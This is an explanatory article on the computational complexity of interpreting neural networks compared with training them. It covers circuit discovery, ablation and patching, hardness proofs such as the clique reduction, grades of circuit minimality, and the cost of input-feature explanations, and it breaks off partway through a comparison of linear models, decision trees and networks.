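# Is interpreting a neural network computationally harder than training it?

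## Interpreting and training as computational problems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training automatically sets the weights so that the function does something useful, such as recognizing objects or predicting the next word of a text. Interpreting a network means finding an account of how it produces its outputs and checking that the account is right. Researchers in theoretical computer science and AI safety have not settled whether interpreting a network takes more computation than training it, or whether the difference grows with the network's size. The question matters in AI safety because some researchers hope to judge a system by what goes on inside it.

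Neural networks need interpreting because developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability studies those mechanisms. The paper defines success in practical terms: someone understands a network if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other concrete goal, such as controlling it.

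### A small network and its training

The simplest networks of interest are multilayer perceptrons, which consist of units called neurons arranged in layers. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with one hidden layer. Each input neuron passes on one number. Each hidden neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on the connections, adds them up, and adds its own constant, called the bias. It then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU and written max(0, x). The output neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs.

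Two hidden neurons are enough to compute "exclusive or", or XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

On the input (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. On (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0.

A person chose those weights. In training, a computer starts from random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error with a loss function, for instance the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent then computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the XOR network is right except that its last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. On (1, 1) it gives 0.5 instead of 0, so the loss is 0.25. The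 derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is 1. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to −1.6, and if the other weights stay the same, the loss falls to 0.16. Training a large network repeats this step many times, adjusting all the weights at once.

To study the cost of training mathematically, Bertschinger and colleagues turn it into a yes/no question. Given an architecture (the neurons and their connections), an activation rule such as ReLU, a data set D, a loss function c and a target error γ, are there weights and biases Θ such that

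Σ c(f(x, Θ), y) ≤ γ,

where the sum runs over all examples (x, y) in D? In this form the problem is intractable in the worst case. Bertschinger and colleagues add that gradient descent nevertheless trains networks with millions of neurons, though in general with no guarantee about its running time or about how close it comes to the best weights. The formal question also covers only the error on the training data, whereas people train networks in order to use them on new data.

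In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording described the intuition that interpretation is the harder task. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but after training, millions of weights encode what it has learned. They argued that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produces it than through the resulting connections. They conjectured that the same holds for brains, and that neuroscience would benefit from studying learning and development more closely.

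However, the argument compares the lengths of two descriptions, which don't determine how much computation either task takes. The code is short, but it needs the training data, and running it can take an enormous amount of computing. A one-line explanation of a network might take a very long search to find, while a million-line explanation might be quick to generate but useless to read. So Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect a gap between making a network and understanding it, but they don't show that the gap is computational.

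### Whether an explanation exists, finding it, and checking it

The word "interpreting" covers at least three tasks with different costs, and a toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, keeps them apart. Their network has two input bits and six components:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network combines all six by XOR. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is simply x₂.

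A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed as the part that produces some behavior. It is faithful if it gives the same output as the full network on the inputs it is meant to cover. It is sufficient if it does so with the rest of the network switched off or held fixed.

A short explanation exists here, since v₁ alone reproduces the whole network, but nothing guarantees one in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) notes that the entire network is always a sufficient circuit for itself. The existence of a faithful circuit is therefore informative only if the circuit is small.

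A computer can find the small circuit among six components by trying all 63 non-empty subsets, but a hundred components have about 10³⁰, so researchers use shortcuts. A common one is greedy search, which tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the rest is still faithful. In the toy network, this search discards v₆ and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. The resulting circuit has five components, even though one would be enough.

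Several terms describe how small a circuit is. The circuit {v₁} is minimum, meaning that no smaller faithful circuit exists. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is minimal because it computes x₂ and removing any part of it breaks it, although it is twice the size of the minimum circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it, but its other components may be removable. Even the full network of six components is quasi-minimal, since it fails without v₁.

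Checking an explanation also takes computation. Confirming that v₁ matches the network on one input takes two short runs. Confirming it on every input means testing four inputs here, but each additional input bit doubles that number, and for inputs that vary continuously no list of test cases is complete. Confirming that a circuit is minimum also requires ruling out every smaller circuit. A search runs a check at every step, so the work of finding and the work of checking multiply. By Hadad and colleagues' count, a single greedy pass takes one check per component. If the passes continue until no single component can be removed, the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

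Even a perfect circuit is only part of an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. The mathematical work on circuits measures how computationally hard it is to select the parts and test whether they reproduce the behavior, but not how hard it is to describe what those parts do in terms a person can use.

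### Circuits in practice

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs a task called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) illustrates the task with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model gets roughly 80% of such prompts right. Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another, and sorted them into seven classes. For example, one class moves the right name to the output, and another suppresses the wrong one. They reported that their tests supported this account but also exposed gaps in it. According to *How to use and interpret activation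 patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers don't usually claim that such circuits are the smallest possible, and typically test only that they are sufficient.

One way to run such a test is ablation, which replaces a component's activation (the number it passes on) with zero or an average. In the XOR network with two hidden neurons, setting h₂ to zero leaves the outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) unchanged, because h₂ was already zero on those inputs. On (1, 1), the output changes from 0 to 2. The circuit consisting of h₁ alone is therefore faithful locally, on those three known inputs, but not globally, over all possible inputs. If the test set lacked (1, 1), ablation would misleadingly give this circuit a perfect score.

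Whether the circuit passes also depends on the replacement value. If h₂ is replaced with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, instead of zero, the output is off by 0.5 on the three inputs where the circuit had passed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that in real language models, too, the measured faithfulness of a circuit is sensitive to how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. One response is to use values that actually occur. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) replaces each activation with one drawn at random from a stored sample, arguing that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it would normally be in.

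Patching is a more targeted version of the same idea, in which the experimenter replaces the component's activation with one from a run on a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the patched components carry information about the landmark. Because both prompts are English sentences about a location, patching components that handle only the language or the sentence form does not change the answer.

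Redundancy makes ablation experiments hard to interpret. When researchers ablate one of the heads that move the name in the indirect-object circuit, a backup head partly takes over, so the ablated head looks less important than it is. Testing components in combination would reveal the backup, but there are too many combinations to search exhaustively.

Researchers can avoid searching among a model's original components by training a replacement network. This is a sparse network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that imitates part of the model using units, called features, that are easier to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one to stand in for the perceptron layers of an 18-layer language model. The largest version, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the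 researchers filtered out the easiest ones. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the outputs agree exactly. They caution that exact agreement does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also perturb features and compare how the two networks respond.

With replacement networks, much of the computation needed to find an explanation goes into a second training run. It is uncertain how much new insight that run provides. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models and measured how closely each one reproduces the effect of small input changes on a layer's output. In the late layers, nearly all of the agreement came from features that are essentially the model's own neurons.

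### Complexity classes as shapes of question

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat these problems as feasible and usually contrast polynomial growth with exponential growth, which is much faster. When n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

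The other classes that matter for interpretability differ in the form of the question.

| Class | Form of the question | Example about circuits |
|---|---|---|
| P | A direct calculation settles it | Does this circuit match the network on this input? |
| NP | Is there an X such that …? | Is there a circuit of at most k neurons that matches the network on this input? |
| coNP | Does it hold for all Y? | Does this circuit match the network on every input? |
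| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there an X such that for all Y …? | Is there a circuit of at most k neurons that matches the network on every input? |
| #P | How many X are there? | How many circuits match the network on this input? |

For a question in NP, a "yes" has a short proof, which is a circuit that can be run and compared with the network. For a question in coNP, a "no" has a short proof, namely one input on which the circuit and the network disagree, but a "yes" may have none. Σ₂ᵖ combines the two difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains such classes as games between two players. Here the first player names a circuit and the second looks for an input on which it fails. The answer is "yes" if the first player can name a circuit that fails on no input. A good circuit is not enough to prove a "yes", because it must still be checked against every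 input. The counting problems in #P are relevant to whether random search would work, since it would soon find a good circuit if such circuits were abundant.

A problem that is hard in general can also be manageable when one quantity is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to a quantity k if some algorithm's running time may grow very fast with k but grows only as a fixed polynomial in the overall size n, as in 2ᵏ × n. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about a million steps. If the best algorithm needs nᵏ steps, the same values give 10³⁰. In interpretability, k might be the depth of the network or the size of the circuit. A proof that a problem is W[1]-hard for some k is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to that k.

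Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction, a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A classic example in the encyclopedia reduces 3-SAT to Independent Set. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, given a list of clauses with three options each, whether one can satisfy every clause without contradiction. Independent Set is the problem of deciding, given points joined by lines, whether there are n points of which no two share a line. The reduction turns each clause into a triangle, with one option at each corner, and adds a line between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other. If there are n clauses, picking n unconnected points means picking one option per clause with no contradiction. Any fast method for Independent Set would therefore solve 3-SAT fast too.

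A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time method for a single NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Almost all theorists believe no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

### What a hardness theorem shows

If finding a certain kind of circuit is NP-hard, then no polynomial-time method gives the right answer for every network unless P = NP. The usual proof translates a problem already known to be hard into a neural network whose small circuits correspond to solutions. The hard instances are therefore networks built by hand, with weights chosen to encode that problem.

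Worst-case hardness does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to interpret. Worst-case complexity describes how the time needed for the hardest instance of each size grows as instances get larger, so it does not apply to a single fixed network. Average-case complexity, over instances drawn from a stated distribution, would be closer to what practitioners care about. But proving such a result requires a mathematical description of the networks that training tends to produce, and no generally accepted one exists. Engineers also routinely solve large instances of many NP-complete problems with well-tuned software, so worst-case hardness does not always make a problem impractical to solve.

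Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as the right starting point while so little is known about the space of interpretability problems. They grant that trained networks might have internal structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but judge that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence comes largely from experiments in which existing search methods returned circuits that were unfaithful, larger than necessary or inconsistent with one another. One would expect such failures if the problem were hard, but also if the search methods were poor, so they are weaker evidence than Adolfi and colleagues suggest.

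A polynomial-time algorithm can still require a lot of computation. If the number of checks in a search grows with the square of the number of components, a network with a billion components would need 10¹⁸ checks, each requiring at least one run of the network.

Comparing interpretation with training needs even more care, because training starts from data and an untrained architecture, while circuit search starts from finished weights. Adolfi and colleagues warn that such differences make it difficult to carry results from one area over to the other. The standards for success also tend to differ. In practice, people accept any trained network that performs well enough, while the theorems about circuits mostly concern methods that must succeed on every network. Comparing the difficulty of training in practice with the worst-case difficulty of interpretation would therefore make interpretation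 look harder even if it were not.

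## The hardness of finding circuits

Adolfi and colleagues make the strongest formal case that interpretation is intractable. They turned the things researchers do with circuits, such as isolating, ablating and patching them, into precise computational problems and worked out the complexity class of each. Most of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Many stay hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer is enough.

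The networks are multilayer perceptrons with ReLU neurons, like the XOR network with two hidden neurons, except that the output neuron gives 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A circuit's components are single neurons, and its size is the number of neurons.

### Six questions about circuits

The basic problem is to decide whether a network contains a small sufficient circuit. In the local version, we are given a network, an input x and a limit u, and must decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output on x as the full network when every other neuron is switched off. In the global version, the circuit must match the full network on every possible input.

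A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so removing the whole set destroys the behavior even if the network has backup circuits for it. The computational problem is to decide whether a necessary circuit of at most k neurons exists.

Three more questions concern interventions on the full network. In ablation, the goal is to find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output. In clamping, it is to find at most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a chosen value. Patching starts from a source input y and a set of other inputs. The question is whether there is a single set of at most k neurons such that replacing their activations with those from the run on y makes the network produce the same output as on y for all the other inputs. In the example of the Louvre and the Colosseum, patching such a set would reliably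 change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

The robustness question is whether, for a given set H of neurons and a number k, the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from H. If it does, either H is irrelevant to the behavior or other neurons can make up for the loss.

The table gives the complexity of each question, along with some variants that turn out to be easier or that nobody has classified.

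| Question | Local (known inputs) | Global (every input) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can ablating or clamping at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
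| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons in H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal set of neurons to patch | P | Open |
| Find the neurons that respond to a concept | P | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues also show that each problem marked only "NP-hard" in the table is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ, but its exact complexity is unsettled.

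The difficulty of finding a circuit for a single input lies entirely in choosing the neurons, because the usefulness of each depends on which others the circuit keeps. One run of the network gives every neuron's activation, and one run of a candidate circuit is enough to check it.

A problem with exponentially many candidate solutions can still be easy to solve if it has structure that an algorithm can exploit. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a set of towns by road, but a simple algorithm quickly finds the cheapest one. Adolfi and colleagues warn against concluding that finding circuits is hard just because a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets.

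### A clique problem in disguise

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from a problem called CLIQUE. Given a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, are there k points that are all joined to one another? CLIQUE is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues translate any graph into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which receives the value 1.
2. One neuron for each point, which passes on the input.
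3. One neuron for each line, which computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of the neurons for its two endpoints. It is active only if both of them are.
4. One output neuron, which gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons are active.

The threshold k(k − 1)/2 is the number of lines among k points that are all joined. The size limit for the circuit is

u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2,

which leaves room for that many line neurons, k point neurons, the input and the output.

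With four points A, B, C and D, the lines AB, BC, CA and CD, and k = 3, the network has one input neuron, four point neurons, four line neurons and one output neuron, 10 in total. All four line neurons are active and the threshold is 3, so the output is 1. A circuit can have at most 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. To output 1 as well, it must keep the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three line neurons, which leaves room for at most three point neurons. The line neurons for AB, BC and CA fit within this limit because those lines form a triangle, so they need only the point neurons for A, B and C.

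Replacing the line CA with DA makes the graph a square. Any three of its lines touch all four points, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 neurons and the answer is "no".

The same argument works for any graph and any k. A set of k points has at most k(k − 1)/2 lines between them, and has that many only if every pair is joined. A circuit within the size limit therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points. (A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 lines cannot contain one, so it doesn't need to be translated into a network.) Building the network takes little time, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also give a fast method for finding cliques, and therefore for solving every problem in NP.

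This network also shows that the global question is at least NP-hard. Its single input can only be 0 or 1. When the input is 0, no line neuron is active in any circuit, so every circuit agrees with the network.

To show that the global question is harder still, Adolfi and colleagues use a different problem. It starts from a list of conditions, each on three yes/no variables, such that every setting of the variables meets at least one condition. The task is to decide whether some k of the conditions still cover every setting. This means choosing k conditions and then checking them against all the settings, which is the form of a Σ₂ᵖ question. In the translation, each condition becomes a pair of neurons, and the full network always outputs 1. An extra neuron forces every faithful circuit to keep all the neurons that represent variables. A circuit can therefore be smaller than the full network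 only if it leaves out neurons for some conditions, and it stays faithful only if the remaining conditions cover every setting.

Because the local question is NP-complete, a computer can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem similar to 3-SAT, and engineers have spent decades improving software that solves such problems. The global question has no such efficient translation unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are the same class, which theorists doubt.

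Adolfi and colleagues also think the difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but fails on other inputs. Agreement on a finite sample never guarantees agreement elsewhere, so such failures can be explained without a complexity theorem. But the theorem also implies that no efficient general method is likely to find small circuits without this problem.

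### Shallow networks and small circuits

Finding circuits is hard even in shallow networks. The clique networks all have four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph. Restricting the search to small circuits doesn't make the problem easier, because the size of the circuit depends only on k and not on the number of points.

Theorists believe no method can find circuits in time that grows explosively with the depth of the network and the size of the circuit, but only polynomially with the total number of neurons. On the clique networks, such a method's running time would grow explosively only with k, which would make CLIQUE fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k. But CLIQUE is W[1]-hard for k, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. The same holds when several other quantities are small at once, including the numbers of inputs and outputs and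 the largest weight and bias. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits.

An exhaustive search for a ten-neuron circuit would have to try about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of neurons in a network of 1,000 neurons and about 2.8 × 10⁵³ in a network of a million. Better algorithms can search faster, but probably not fast enough to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

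The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when depth and width are both small, because the whole network is then small and the algorithm can try every subset of neurons. Even a network with four layers of ten neurons each has about 10¹² subsets.

### Approximate answers

Researchers would usually accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) had already shown in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum is as hard as finding the smallest one. If a fast method always came within five neurons of the minimum, one could connect six copies of the relevant part of a clique network and apply the method to the combined network. The resulting circuit would have at most five extra neurons across the six copies, so at least one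 copy would have none, and its circuit would be an exact solution. The same argument works for any fixed number of extra neurons.

The second version allows an error proportional to the size of the circuit. Some NP-hard problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which gets within any chosen margin of the best answer, such as 10% or 1%, in time that is polynomial for each margin. Both papers prove that sufficient circuits have no such scheme unless P = NP. The proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a graph that touches every line.

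However, the theorems on sufficient circuits don't exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest one. Such a circuit would often be good enough to study. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove the stronger result that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within any constant factor of the smallest size.

The hardness results also cover methods that sometimes fail. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method solves any of the hard problems in the table with high probability on every network, or on all but a small number of networks. The results also rule out a method that always gives the right answer but runs fast only with high probability. They don't rule out a method that works on nearly all networks, because "a small number" limits the count of errors, not the share of networks on which the method fails. The number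 of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a method that failed on one network in a million would still make an exponentially growing number of errors.

Random or heuristic search might also succeed if good circuits were plentiful. They may be, but the counting results show that finding out how plentiful they are is intractable in general. In the clique networks, each clique of k points corresponds to exactly one circuit of the required size, so counting circuits is as hard as counting cliques.

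Having many circuits would also have a drawback. If all four points in the example were joined to one another, the graph would contain four triangles, and the network would have four different sufficient circuits of eight neurons. A search would find one more easily, but there would be no reason to prefer that one to the other three as the explanation. Adolfi and colleagues describe this effect of redundancy as a trade-off between ease of search and identifiability.

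### What a computer can find quickly

Quasi-minimality is a much weaker requirement, since only one known component, called the breaking point, has to be indispensable. Adolfi and colleagues find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, until none are left, the network passes the faithfulness test at the start and fails it at the end. At some step, then, removing a single neuron must turn a pass into a fail. The algorithm tests the circuit halfway along this sequence. If it passes, a breaking point lies in the second half, and if it fails, one lies in the first half. Repeating this halves the range each time, until a passing circuit and a failing one differ by a single neuron.

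The circuit that the search returns can depend heavily on the order in which it removes components. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines six components by XOR to output x₂: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂ and v₆ = 0. Suppose the search removes components from v₁ upward. Removing v₁, v₂ and v₃ changes the output to 0, so the test fails. Removing only v₁ also gives 0. The search stops after these two tests and returns the entire network, with v₁ as the breaking point.

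If the search removes components from v₆ downward, the first test leaves v₁, v₂ and v₃, which correctly give x₂. The second test also removes v₃, and the circuit fails. The search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}, with v₃ as the breaking point. This circuit is half the size, but we learn little from its breaking point about how the network computes x₂. The component v₃ matters only because it cancels v₂, and v₁ could give x₂ without either of them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to steer the search toward smaller circuits.

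The same idea gives a quasi-minimal set of neurons for patching. Patching the whole set produces the target output on all the listed inputs. The search also identifies one neuron that the set needs, because patching only the others fails to produce that output on at least one input.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easier still. The researcher supplies a set of inputs that contain the concept, a set that don't, and a threshold. A neuron qualifies if its activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. With 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of other things, this takes 200 runs of the network and one pass through the recorded activations. A correlation on those pictures doesn't prove that the network uses the neuron to recognize dogs. But the problem stays tractable even if the researcher also requires that silencing the neuron changes the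 network's behavior.

Checking robustness is manageable when H, the set of neurons being tested, is small. A computer can try removing every subset of H, which takes about a thousand tests for ten neurons and a million for twenty. Each test requires running the network, but the size of the rest of the network has little effect on the number of tests. Checking robustness over every binary input this way also requires the number of input neurons to be small, since twenty neurons in H and twenty input neurons already give about 10¹² combinations.

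### Four grades of minimality

There is a wide gap between quasi-minimal circuits, which are easy to find, and minimum circuits, which are not. Hadad and colleagues describe two intermediate grades, and their toy network has examples of all four grades.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one known component is indispensable | All six components | 6 |
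| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 3 |
| Minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | {v₂, v₄} | 2 |
| Minimum | No smaller faithful circuit exists | {v₁} | 1 |

Hadad and colleagues call the third grade subset-minimal and the fourth cardinally minimal. A locally minimal circuit is not always minimal. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ alone or v₃ alone changes the output, because each cancels the other, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were essential.

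The circuit {v₁, …, v₅}, where greedy search stopped earlier, has the same weakness. Hadad and colleagues present it as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it also meets their definition of local minimality, since none of the five components can be removed on its own.

Each grade requires a different number of faithfulness tests. For 100 components, the quadratic bound on repeated greedy passes is 10,000 tests. The exact worst case, in which each pass removes only one component, is 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests.

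| Search | Guarantee | Tests for 100 components | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About 7 | 7 seconds |
| One greedy pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to 5,050 | Up to 84 minutes |
| Every subset | Minimum | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 4 × 10²² years |

These figures don't include the computation each test requires, which can be much greater when a circuit has to match the network on every possible input. A binary search for a globally faithful circuit among 100 components would still need only about seven tests, but each could be intractable. This helps explain why the global entry for quasi-minimal circuits is open.

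Greedy search goes wrong in the toy network because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if this never happens. When the test is monotonic, one greedy pass is enough to reach a minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if the current circuit would be unfaithful without it. Any smaller circuit inside that one must then also be unfaithful without the component, so later removals can't make it dispensable.

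Ordinary tests, which switch off the components outside the circuit or fix their values, are not always monotonic, because parts of a network can cancel one another's effects. Hadad and colleagues prove that some stricter tests, which require a verifier, are monotonic under certain conditions.

Even then, a minimal circuit may be much larger than the minimum one. Suppose a circuit works if it contains component a, or if it contains both b and c. A greedy search that removes a first will end with {b, c}. To find the minimum, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Here the smallest are {a, b} and {a, c}. If the test is monotonic, the minimum circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set, in this case {a}. Finding that set is again NP-complete, and there may be too many blocking sets to list. But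 existing solvers often handle such problems well, and even a partial list gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit.

### How far the theorems reach

Adolfi and colleagues use their results to interpret the behavior of existing tools. Their example is an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the network's behavior. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its circuits can have many superfluous parts and why its results vary with the settings. The explanation is plausible, but how often such methods fail on trained models has to be measured by experiment, since it doesn't follow from the theorems.

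The theorems apply directly to circuits of single neurons in perceptrons. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain perceptron layers, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in those models. But many researchers look for circuits of attention heads or of features in a replacement network, and the clique construction doesn't automatically carry over to those searches.

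The hand-built networks in the proofs are also very unlike trained ones. In several proofs, Adolfi and colleagues set the input weights to zero, so the network ignores its input. They take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in selecting neurons, not in the nature of the inputs.

Many of the constructions use binary inputs and outputs. The theorems about approximation relax the requirement on circuit size but still require exactly the right output. In practice, researchers usually accept a circuit whose output is close to the model's. It is not known whether that tolerance makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues point out that moving from whole numbers to continuous ones makes some problems much easier, but not others. Linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints, is in P, but becomes NP-complete if every variable must be 0 or 1.

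The most important gap in the table may be the difficulty of finding a minimal circuit, meaning one with no superfluous parts. Such a circuit would often satisfy a researcher, even if the network contained a smaller one. The equivalent problem for graphs is easy. To find a set of points that touches every line and has no superfluous points, one can start with all the points and go through them one by one, discarding any that aren't needed. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. The same contrast holds for circuits when the faithfulness test is monotonic. When it isn't, nobody has shown whether finding a minimal circuit is easy or hard, even for a single input.

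Adolfi and colleagues write that intractability in the general case "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". They recommend looking for quantities that are small in real networks and make the search tractable, asking more modest questions whose answers are still useful, and working out what structure trained networks have so that algorithms can exploit it. They also suggest searching for circuits at a higher level of abstraction than the single neuron.

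Adolfi and colleagues were more pessimistic in their 2024 paper. They disputed the belief that artificial networks are easy to reverse-engineer because we can fully inspect and manipulate them, unlike brains. Since even the basic circuit questions are hard with full access to every weight, they argued, access alone doesn't make a network easy to understand. They also cautioned against treating interpretability as a shortcut to safety, and against putting off safety problems in the hope of solving them after training.

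The quasi-minimal algorithms in the later paper partly justify its more hopeful tone, but they do less to answer the concern about safety. All the tractable entries in the table are local, meaning they concern inputs the researcher already has, whereas a safety guarantee would also have to cover untried inputs. Among the problems the table covers, the only efficient method for untried inputs is the robustness check, which requires both a small set of suspect neurons and a small number of inputs.

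## The cost of explaining a decision and of checking the explanation

A circuit explains a decision through the network's internal parts. Other explanations point to features of the input, such as the answers on a loan application that led a network to reject it. In the worst case, finding a small explanation of this kind is also intractable, and so is checking a proposed one if the model is a neural network.

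### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose a lender's network takes three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job (x₁), a high income (x₂) and existing debts (x₃). It approves the loan if the applicant has both a steady job and a high income, or has no debts. The function, (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃, comes from *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), which draws it as a small ReLU network.

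A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the network's decision whatever values the other features take. If a network approves only applicants who have no debts or who have both a steady job and a high income, then an applicant with all three features has two sufficient reasons for approval. One is the absence of debts, and the other is the job and income together. Both are minimal, because removing any feature from either set would leave one that no longer guarantees approval. Only the first is minimum, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features.

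A contrastive reason is a set of features that someone could change to reverse the decision. No single change would make the lender reject this applicant, but losing the job and taking on debts would, so {x₁, x₃} is a contrastive reason, as is {x₂, x₃}. Every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, because the decision can't change while all the features in a sufficient reason stay the same.

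### Linear models, trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proposed judging how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. They compared ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model, all with yes/no inputs and outputs. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree checks one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a decision.

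| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many settings of the other features lead to a "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

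Linear models are easy to explain because each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ is at least 6, and all three features are 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees only 5 points, but fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees 8, so those two form a sufficient reason. No single feature is enough, since x₁ has the largest weight and falls short. In general, to check whether any k features are enough, one sorts the features by how much they support the decision and tests the top k.

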